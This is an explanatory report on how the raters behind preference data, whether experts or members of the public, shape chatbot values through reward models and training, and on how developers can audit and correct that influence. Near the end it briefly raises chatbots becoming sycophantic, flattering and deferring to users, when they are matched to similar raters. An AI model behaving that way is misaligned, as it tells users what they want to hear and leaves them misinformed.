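Xu and colleagues reverse the labels that one reward model predicted worst, then test how well another reward model learns the altered set. This makes the test easier, so a developer with real annotators would probably need more than 6–7%. They justify the change by saying that the original labels contain many mistakes, and training on the altered conversation labels did raise the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. With a panel of experts, though, the labels that a model predicts poorly may be the ones the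 developer hired the panel to provide.

The human labels also improved accuracy little by themselves. Xu and colleagues normally counted each human label four times and removed many of the doubtful machine labels from the training data. Without those two steps, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 75.8%. With them, accuracy reached 87.7%.

Labelling in several rounds beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2 percentage points. But using very small batches brought no clear benefit, and each batch added computing time and another wait for the annotators. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, far fewer than the 313 in Asghari and colleagues' method.

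### Reviewer-style and user-style feedback

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared polished and casual feedback in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce each answer when given the feedback it had received. To get good answers from the trained model, they put praise before a new question, and the model wrote the kind of answer that tends to earn praise.

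The model scored 27.0% on five mathematics tests before training. It scored 35.3% after training on feedback in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% after training on feedback in the style of an ordinary user, so the ordinary-user style produced about 70% as much improvement as the professional style.

The 2.5-point difference is weak evidence of how much expertise helps, because GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of feedback in a single response to the same answer. The "user" and the "reviewer" therefore had the same knowledge of mathematics, whereas a real layperson might miss the mistake. The result suggests that precise, well-organised comments help somewhat more than vague ones when the same judge writes both.

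In this experiment, written comments had no clear advantage over scores. In the main comparison, the best model trained on comments reached 38.7%, and one trained on GPT-5-nano's scores reached 38.4%. Both peaked within 30 steps. Scores may work better in mathematics than in story-writing because a grader can more easily tell whether an answer is right.

Some comments made training unstable. Feedback that praised conciseness led the model to write shorter answers, which drew more praise for conciseness. The researchers had to filter out comments about length. A panel of doctors who often praise short answers could have a similar effect on a chatbot.

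### Experiments with human specialists

The largest reported reduction in training data with human experts comes from a test of software that detects unsafe advertisements. Google Research (2025) announced the test in August, and *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), summarises it under Google's title. A language model labelled a large pool of advertisements, software found confusing examples where the two categories overlapped, and experts labelled only those. The team retrained the model and repeated the process until the model's agreement with the experts stopped improving.

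The experiments replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250–450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. The 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts improved by 55–65%. The technology site KOCPC reports that the performance of a smaller, 1.8-billion-parameter model stayed about the same. These tests used about 220 to 400 times fewer labels, well short of the 10,000-fold reduction in the title.

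Because Google replaced the crowd with experts and random examples with chosen ones at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The test also measured agreement with experts, so any difference between the crowd's standards and the experts' counted against the crowd's labels, no matter how many there were.

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used psychiatric clinicians more sparingly. Five language models graded simulated consultations, and a clinician picked the best of the five assessments only when too few of the models agreed. The researchers used these choices to train small grading models, which scored 0.944 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A general-purpose model scored 0.677 and crowdworkers scored 0.904.

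Graders like these could serve as a proxy reward, but the experiment didn't use them to train a chatbot. Their agreement with clinicians is only partly due to the clinicians' choices, because the graders were first trained on the five models' own assessments. Crowdworkers came close to the clinicians without any such training.

In other medical experiments the gains were smaller or harder to interpret. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) used direct preference optimisation to improve a model's nursing notes on heart failure. On most measures, training closed 20–40% of the gap to reference notes that GPT and human experts had produced together, but one measure did not change significantly. Several of the measures compare wording, so a note can score better without being safer for the patient. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*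 (2025) reports that better algorithmic results did not necessarily mean better clinical decisions.

Cha's experiment with chest X-rays used human doctors, but it measured the benefit of preparing them and had no lay labellers for comparison.

### Human corrections in robot learning

Robot experiments give better evidence about elapsed time, because real people correct physical robots in real time. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator watched a robot practise and took over with a hand controller when it got into trouble. A separate program detected whether each attempt had succeeded. The robot reached 100% success within 1 to 2.5 hours on nearly every task, from plugging in a memory card to assembling a shelf, but fitting a timing belt took six hours.

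The corrections helped much more in some tasks than in others. The researchers removed them in three tasks and gave the robot 200 demonstrations in advance instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard, but it stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

How the robot used the corrections mattered just as much. When it only imitated its human operators, as in the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues, it succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and 2% of the time with the timing belt. On most tasks, it had about as much human help as it did with reinforcement learning, which let it practise beyond what the operators had shown it and keep whatever worked.

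Corrections can also slow training. Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that end in success, because the software may attribute the operator's success to the robot's earlier position. *ROVE* (2026) treats human interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality, and cites research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused sudden jumps and worse behaviour afterwards.

Newer methods need less human help. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% success without assistance on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. *Res-HIL* (2026) records elapsed time and the share of it under human control separately. On an easy peg-in-hole task, its robot passed 90% success within a few minutes, with less human control than the 2024 method needed.

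A third method shows why a developer should track both figures. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cut average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes and the share of robot movement under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%, while success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. Multiplying the averages gives the operator's time at the controls, which fell by nearly half, from roughly 38 minutes to 20. But if the operator has to watch the whole session, the time they are paid for fell by only 22%.

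In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), replacing people's judgements of whether the robot had succeeded with a learned classifier lowered the success rate and made training no faster. The classifier sometimes recorded a success while the robot was still recovering from a mistake. Removing human corrections also lowered the success rate, and it made training take longer.

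These operators needed skill at steering a robot, which is different from a psychiatrist's or lawyer's expertise. Their tasks also had an agreed end point. Everyone can see whether the memory card is in its slot, but two therapists can disagree about whether a reply to a worried parent succeeded.

### The comparison nobody has run

A developer could measure what expertise adds to a chatbot's training by training several copies of the same model on the same cases. Specialists would give feedback to one copy, general annotators to another and a language model to a third. The developer would record the number of judgements, training steps and days each copy took, along with the total cost, and a separate group of specialists would rate the results. None of these experiments made this comparison. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and their approach has not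 yet been tested with human critics.

Disagreement among experts could change the numbers considerably. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, but they all followed the same instructions, which included a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophising, so the proxy had only one set of preferences to learn. If it had to learn from psychiatrists A and C, it would read praise from one and criticism from the other for the same missing disclaimer.

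## How a panel's values pass into the model

The standard for disclaimers that a chatbot learns depends on the developer's choices as well as the ratings from psychiatrists A and C. The developer decides whom to recruit, what to tell them, how to combine their ratings and how heavily to train the model on the result.

### Six steps from a panel to a chatbot

Suppose a parent says their daughter has asked for space, and half of all therapists would respond by asking a question first, while the other half would talk about boundaries. A chatbot that mirrored the profession would write each kind of reply about half the time.

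The developer recruits its panel through one professional network, where 80% of therapists happen to prefer the question. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes similar single-source recruitment, but for testing models rather than training them. The researchers invited physicians from a mailing list of 13,000 members of a medical college in Spain, and they warn that the panel probably shares any bias among the people on that list. To protect privacy, they stored no ages, specialities or years of experience, so nobody can check later how typical the physicians were.

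The developer's instructions can also influence the panel's choices. If the guide says that a good reply explores the user's feelings, some therapists who would have talked about boundaries may follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows this kind of effect in a simple delivery game. Researchers taught people a particular way to compare two stretches of play, let them practise with feedback, and then collected 50 comparisons from each person. One group learned to judge play by how far it fell short of the best available. Rewards learned from that group's choices led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from a control group's.

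The rating format then discards information, since a preference comparison doesn't record how strongly each therapist feels.

Pooling the therapists' judgments can discard more of their disagreement. If three therapists judge each conversation and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the chance that at least two pick the question is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. The panel's 80/20 split becomes about 90/10 in the training data.

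The reward model also has to score replies to messages that the panel never saw. It might learn from the parent's case that therapists like questions, and then reward a reply that asks a question when someone only wants a clinic's opening hours.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot against those scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80/20 split gives a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either reply before training, its odds at the theoretical optimum are

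$$\frac{\pi(\text{question})}{\pi(\text{boundaries})} = e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. At β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, which reproduces the panel's split. At β = 0.5 they are 16 to 1.

| How the developer pools votes | Question's share of the data | Question's share of replies, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
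| Keeps every vote | 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.99% |
| Keeps the majority of three | 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

With majority voting and β at 0.5, a view that half of all therapists hold would appear in about 1 reply in 75. This would happen even though no therapist made a mistake and the panel included people who held that view. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the shift would usually be smaller.

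### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The most direct evidence that changing the raters changes a model comes from ratings by members of the public, not experts. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference. Each person rated five chatbot replies on gender-related subjects, scoring them from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The replies came from an open model without safety filtering, so many of them contained something people could object to. About three people rated each reply, and raters disagreed on 85% of the replies.

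Some of the disagreement was linked to gender, politics and race. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the five-point scale.

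The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate copies of seven models, with equal amounts of data from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'.

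In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original replies more harshly produced the model with the better score. This doesn't show that the harsher group judged better, because GPT-4o-mini, which gave the scores, may rate emotional awareness more as some people would than as others would. The researchers found that its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but experts from another group might have agreed with it less.

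The size of these effects depends on the quality being rated. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness added only 8.3 points, and the difference between models trained on different political groups' ratings was more than half that, at 4.9 points. Members of the same group also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, so a rater's gender or politics is a weak predictor of how they will judge a particular reply.

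The ratings seemed to change only the quality that people had rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were as emotionally aware as models trained on men's.

Ali and colleagues also varied the pooling method, with larger effects than a change of group had on toxicity:

| How the developer handles disagreement | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keeps every rating | 24.2 |
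| Averages the ratings for each reply | 22.9 |
| Takes a majority vote | 15.8 |
| Keeps one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keeps only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

They conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. DICES, a collection of safety ratings for AI conversations that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, had already treated it that way. But keeping every rating also gave the models more data, with 5,475 ratings, while keeping only unanimous ones left about 260 of the 1,761 replies. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both give each reply a single rating, and averaging did much better. If three people rate a reply 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority vote is 2 and the average is 3, so averaging gives the person who objected some influence.

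The rating scale mattered less. A five-point scale lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, a three-point scale by 22.5 and a yes-or-no scale by 19.8. The yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings, so the model had less data to learn from.

### How a majority grows during training

In that experiment, nobody controlled how many people held each opinion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controlled this by using survey answers in place of raters. The questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions put to American adults, which Santurkar and colleagues compiled for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Researchers can use OpinionQA to compare a finished model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups, which can show whose opinions the model resembles but not how it acquired them.

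Liu and colleagues picked questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, such as Democrats and Republicans, or college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education. They trained three open models on mixtures in which one group supplied anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers. On questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answer more often than that group's share of the data, by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points depending on the model and the pair of groups. If Democrats supplied 70% of the answers, for example, a model with a 12-point excess would give their answer 82% of the time.

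On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned toward the larger group, but usually by less than its share of the data. A panel's values can therefore spread to new cases without being amplified. Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, though their answers still reflected the mix of groups in the data.

The training method also affected how much models amplified the majority. They amplified it most when training ended with direct preference optimisation or with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and least when it ended with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The researchers suggest that a model learns little from this form of reinforcement learning once it gives nearly the same answer every time.

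The opinions a model learned first could also be hard to replace. When a model had already learned one party's answers, further supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of both parties' answers brought it back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation on the same mix left it nearly as partisan as before, and shifting a strongly partisan model took data with a clear majority of the other party's answers. If a developer trains a model on one panel's comparisons and later adds a more balanced panel, the model may therefore still favour the first panel's views.

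These mixtures exaggerate real divisions because they use each group's most common answer to represent the whole group. On many of the questions, Democrats and Republicans had similar spreads of opinion, and their most common answers differed only narrowly.

### Countries, neutral conversations and writing habits

Reward models already in use fit some people's preferences better than others'. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on PRISM, which records how more than 1,500 people around the world scored chatbot replies. The study measured how often each reward model favoured the reply the person had scored higher. Agreement differed by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served regions, with gaps of 3.5 to 8.4 points for ethnicity and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. Comparing the best with the worst makes gaps look larger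 when some groups are small, and the smallest regional gap could easily have arisen by chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that the regional gaps arise because labelling work is concentrated in places with good English and low wages. They didn't test this, but two of the reward models started from the same base model, learned from different datasets, and had regional gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points, which suggests that the preference data contributes to the gaps. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, which found that preference training improved models' performance more for some locations than for others.

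It is harder to show that raters' opinions pass into a model through conversations that contain no opinions. Researchers trained separate copies of a half-billion-parameter model on choices from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM's neutral conversations. They then compared each copy's answers with national opinion surveys. No copy was reliably closer to the opinions of the country it had learned from, and all four were closest to American and British opinion. There were slight differences in style, as the American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks. The model and the datasets may be too small to reveal a weak effect, but the result does not support the idea that ordinary preference data passes on its raters' politics.

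Models can easily pick up the style of the people who write their training examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. In one of them, 84 people wrote more than 5,000 questions, and the most productive wrote 24% of the total. A language model could recognise that person's questions quite reliably. When the researchers trained a model on some writers and tested it on others, its accuracy on this dataset fell by up to 23 percentage points. The drop was not simply due to harder questions, because adding a few of a new writer's questions to the training data raised accuracy on that writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets.

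The effect was marginal in the third dataset, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues studied writers, not raters, so their results apply most directly to experts who write ideal answers or criticism. If three psychiatrists write most of the ideal answers, a chatbot may learn their favourite phrases along with their clinical judgement.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

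Unlike those experiments, the study in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) trained models on specialists' judgements. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each labelled the same 60 cases on a scale from A, for a relatively stable patient, to E, for one with severe cardiovascular instability. They based each label on six pieces of information, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database.

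The programs often disagreed. The average kappa between two of them was 0.255, and for individual pairs it ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Two consultants show how an expert's habits carried over:

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases labelled C (middle of the scale) | 2 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Training cases labelled E (most severe) | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| New records the program labelled C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
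| New records the program labelled E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Each program reproduced its own consultant's labels comparatively well, which suggests that each consultant followed a fairly steady rule. But on the new records, agreement between the two programs was low (kappa 0.27).

The eleven programs agreed less about patients who were about to leave intensive care alive (kappa 0.174) than about those who were about to die (0.267). This may be because consultants differ more over how much risk to accept when a patient seems to be recovering. But the consultants labelled only how ill each patient was, and the researchers translated those labels into predictions about discharge and death.

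Some of the disagreement must also come from the small amount of data. Two programs trained on different sets of 60 labels from the same consultant would differ somewhat, but the researchers had no repeat labels to measure how much. Their programs were simple classifiers, not chatbots, and each learned from one person instead of a panel.

Taking a majority vote of all eleven consultants did not help. The program trained on that vote scored 0.254, on a scale from 0 to 1, for matching what happened to patients, while one trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose labels were easiest to learn scored 0.438. Hospital records could show that this selection worked. No such record exists for the reply to the parent, and the same selection might just remove therapists whose views are complicated.

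### Values from pretraining

A chatbot can share its panel's values without having learned them from the panel. It may have picked them up in pretraining, when it learned to predict vast amounts of text before receiving any expert feedback. A study of one finished chatbot can't separate these two sources. Ali and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their group comparisons because they started from the same models when training on each group's ratings.

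Under the earlier formula, training on the same 80/20 panel multiplies the chatbot's odds of asking the parent a question by 4^(1/β), so a starting model's habits can survive. If the chatbot asks a question only 10% of the time before training, that share rises to 31% at β = 1 and 64% at β = 0.5. At β = 1, it still usually talks about boundaries, although four-fifths of the panel prefer the question.

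That calculation assumes the reward model has learned only from the panel, but reward models start out as language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Words about relationships, such as "love", took an average of 5 of the top 10 places in the Gemma-based models and 3.67 in the Llama-based ones. Words about individual freedom and achievement took none in the Gemma-based models and an average of 2.33 in the Llama-based ones. The original Gemma and Llama models had the same leanings.

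The researchers then trained new reward models from both families on the same preference data with the same settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, before it had closed. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Even that many did not close the gap between either family and a third, Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still differed after more than 630,000 pairs.

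Few expert panels supply that much data. Sword Health used about 30,000 preference samples. Collecting 100,000 comparisons would cost about $275,000 at Mercor's average rate and the lawyers' median speed. However, one-word answers differ greatly from a counselling conversation, and general preference data may contain little about love or freedom. A panel that repeatedly judged the question at issue might need far fewer comparisons to override the values the model started with.

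In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four models from the Qwen and Llama families diverged from the same demographic groups of annotators when judging harmful posts. They also suspect that pretraining is the cause, but all four models had already gone through instruction training, so similar feedback data could have produced the pattern instead.

### Example answers, written policies and AI feedback

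The answers a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning may shape its values more than the preference comparisons it learns from afterwards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout training. They put 550 questions to each version of a model and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. On immigration, the share of neutral answers from one model rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of fine-tuning. The same model became more supportive instead when it imitated a different dataset.

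Further training on two popular preference datasets changed the models' answers much less. The researchers call the changes minimal, though one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies differed in style or length but took similar positions, so the comparisons contained little information about values. When the researchers built pairs whose replies took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation raised one model's supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. Another method, which strongly penalised departures from the starting model, barely changed them.

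This means the few experts on a panel who write ideal replies could have more influence than the many who compare replies. It also means a panel can pass on a value through comparisons only if the replies differ on it. For example, if both replies talk about boundaries, a therapist who would prefer to ask a question can't vote for that.

The developer's written policy also shapes the model's values. OpenAI's taxonomy ruled out affirming a user's delusions, so a chatbot that avoids this may be following the company's rule as much as its clinicians' judgement. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, goes further by having a model apply principles set out in advance. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass disagreement among people and may impose a narrow set of values.

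AI-generated feedback can also closely resemble experts' feedback. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), researchers used AI to generate preferences between counselling replies and hired two psychotherapists to check 200 of them. One therapist agreed with 92% of the labels and the other with 85%, about as often as they agreed with each other (87%). But both applied the researchers' list of counselling principles, and therapists with a different list might have agreed with the labels less. A chatbot trained on these labels would get its values from the principles and the labelling model, with the therapists serving only as a check.

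A labelling model can pass on values even when the questions have nothing to do with them. Liu and colleagues trained models to favour one group's opinions, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one each of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Smaller models trained on those answers leaned toward the same group's opinions in every combination they tested, including when the two models came from different families. A developer that uses a model to label routine medical questions, and has physicians label the difficult ones, could therefore pass on the labelling model's opinions through routine answers that nobody checked for values.

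## Testing for a panel's values and correcting them

A developer can look for a panel's values in the feedback, in the reward model trained on it and in the finished chatbot. Checking the feedback saves the most work, because the developer can still change the instructions or recruit more people before training starts.

### Finding preferences in the feedback

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues turn a set of preference comparisons into a list of readable preferences. Their software represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers, then subtracts one reply's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four features from a set of 32.

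GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if another model can use it to pick out the feature in new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

They applied the method to seven public datasets, none of which came from a specialist panel. Some of the preferences conflict:

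| Dataset | Who chose the replies | Feature of the reply | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| PRISM | People around the world | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| LMArena | Visitors to a website that compares chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
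| Community Alignment | Annotators discussing their values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The HH-RLHF preference is about the same choice the two therapists disagreed about when responding to the parent's message. If a developer mixed that dataset with comparisons from therapists who prefer to ask questions first, the two sources would train the chatbot in opposite directions.

A feature doesn't show why people chose as they did. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, so they probably weren't hostile to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the replies, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

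The first two steps need no votes, so a developer can take them before paying any experts. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but PRISM's replies differed mostly in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed in content. If a developer finds that the replies rarely differ on a value it wants to learn about, it can generate pairs that do.

The features captured only about 67% of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because their representation of a reply probably doesn't record whether it is right. The method might show that physicians prefer replies with warnings, but not that the figures in those warnings were wrong.

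### Inferring each rater's rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) model each rater separately, using only that rater's labels. A language model first lists things a conversation might contain, such as a mention of a weapon or a follow-up question from the chatbot. Software then marks which of these appear in each conversation and learns rules that reproduce the rater's labels. One rule might be "unsafe if the user discusses a dangerous plan and the chatbot changes the subject". A conversation counts as safe unless a rule applies.

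The researchers tested the method on two simulated raters, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules reflected this difference. When five language models acted as raters, the rules reproduced 71–83% of their labels.

They then studied DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, and compared raters' rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle either matter, so the developer needs to decide on a policy rather than retrain the raters.

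Oesterling and colleagues also found rules that distinguished groups of raters. In one conversation, the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, but raters with no more than a high-school education called it safe. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe, and a majority vote would have discarded those objections.

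This method shows which rule fits a rater's labels but not the rater's reasons. The rules can only count against a reply, so they couldn't represent a psychiatrist who forgives a missing disclaimer because the reply is warm. With only 350 conversations, some rules probably fit by chance. A developer should test an important rule by editing a conversation so the rule no longer applies and asking the rater to judge the edited version.

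### Auditing the reward model

A reward model can reflect values that nobody on the panel expressed, so it needs a separate check. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to survey questions, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of different groups of people.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on which model it was. The seven models scored from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, against everyone in PRISM. But on the American survey questions in OpinionQA, the order of demographic groups from best matched to worst tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched Southerners with less formal education best.

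A reward model can closely match a group's survey answers without having learned the group's opinions, because a model that gives every answer nearly the same score will come closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Survey answers are also very different from replies in a conversation.

Elle also tried describing a group in the prompt to make the reward models score answers as its members would. This had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the description. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond better. A developer should still check that such a description works before relying on it to represent patients or another profession.

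*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what a reward model learned from the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dataset's conversations for 19 features, including harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then estimated each feature's "imprint", the number of points it added to the reward, before and after training on the dataset.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a harmless reply would have beaten an otherwise equal harmful one about 30% of the time before training and 89% afterwards. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

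The before-and-after comparison helps separate what an expert panel taught the model from what the model already favoured. A developer could label whether each reply asks a question first, gives a firm recommendation or mentions that the chatbot is an AI. If the imprint of mentioning AI rises sharply after training on psychiatrist C's ratings, the model has probably learned C's rule about disclaimers.

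After training, the reward model still scored the reply the human had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. Some of those human choices may have been careless, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time in pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human both before and after training. But two language models can also make the same mistakes about what is helpful. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that using one model to check another can become circular, and that they had no systematic way to find every unwanted feature.

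### A panel-swap test

These audits can suggest that a chatbot has taken on a panel's values. A developer can measure the effect directly by training two copies of the same model, each on a different panel's feedback, and comparing them.

Suppose the therapists on one panel trained in an exploratory tradition and those on the other in a more directive one. Both panels judge the same pairs of replies. The developer trains a separate chatbot on each panel's judgments, keeping the base model, instructions, number of comparisons and training settings the same. The developer then gives both chatbots the same new prompts and counts how often each asks a question before offering advice.

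Judges from outside both panels should do the counting, without knowing which panel trained which chatbot. They should first record what each reply does, because asking them which reply is better would bring in their own values. The developer can separately ask patients and other therapists about the quality of the replies.

If each chatbot asks a question about half the time, the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of 5 percentage points is

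$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

for each chatbot. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A 10-point difference needs about 390 prompts and a 3-point difference about 4,360. With only 300 prompts, the test would miss a 5-point difference about three times out of four.

A 5-point difference is realistic. In the nearest equivalent study, which used ratings from members of the public, Ali and colleagues found that models differed by 3.5 to 4.9 points depending on whose ratings they learned from.

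The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If the developer writes ten versions of each of 157 situations, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,570 prompts provide only as much information as about 420 independent ones. Giving both chatbots the same prompts reduces the number needed, to about 785 independent prompts if their results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

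More prompts can't remove the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data can produce different chatbots because they start from different random seeds. Suppose the share of replies that ask a question typically varies by 2 percentage points between runs. With one run per panel, the difference between two panels would typically vary by 2.8 points even if the panels had no effect. Averaging five runs per panel would reduce that to about 1.3 points.

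The developer should also split one panel in half at random and train a separate model on each half's feedback. If these two models differ as much as the models trained on the two full panels, the difference between the panels may reflect a few individuals rather than a school of therapy. To draw conclusions about the schools, the developer would need several panels from each.

Collecting 2,000 comparisons from each of the two panels would cost about $11,000, at the earlier estimate of $2.75 per comparison. Judging 3,140 replies at a minute each would add about $4,500 at Mercor's average rate. But 2,000 comparisons might barely change the chatbot, and then the test would find no difference even if the two panels disagreed strongly. The test also can't detect a bias that both panels share.

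### Changing who answers and what they answer

If swapping panels changes the chatbot, the developer can recruit people with both outlooks. This also raises the effective panel size, but the data will look less consistent and cost more to collect. If the split on a question changes from 80/20 to 60/40, the majority is only 10 points above half instead of 30, so it takes about nine times as many votes to find out which reply the majority prefers.

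Recruitment alone may not change the chatbot much, because training can still turn a 60/40 split among panel members into a near-certain choice by the chatbot. The developer also has to change what it asks the panel or how it uses the answers.

One such change is to ask one group the technical questions and another the value questions, as in the arthritis case. The developer then needs at least two judgements instead of one and has to coordinate two groups, but can correct a factual mistake without overruling anyone's attitude to risk.

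### Keeping raters' judgements separate

A developer can also learn a separate set of preferences for each rater. Movva and colleagues tried this with one feature, whether a reply used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators liked lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers started from the annotators' overall preference and adjusted it for each person using up to 16 of that person's conversations.

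This improved predictions of each person's other choices by up to 1.1 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The gain is small, but the adjustment needed little data and changed only one feature. A developer could use this to let users choose how replies are formatted without also matching the replies to their politics.

The method requires a record of who made each judgement, and the developer must still decide whose preferences should apply to which user. Matching each user with the rater most like them might make a chatbot agree with people too readily. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) therefore proposes measuring changes in flattery and deference as well as how closely the chatbot matches a group's opinions.

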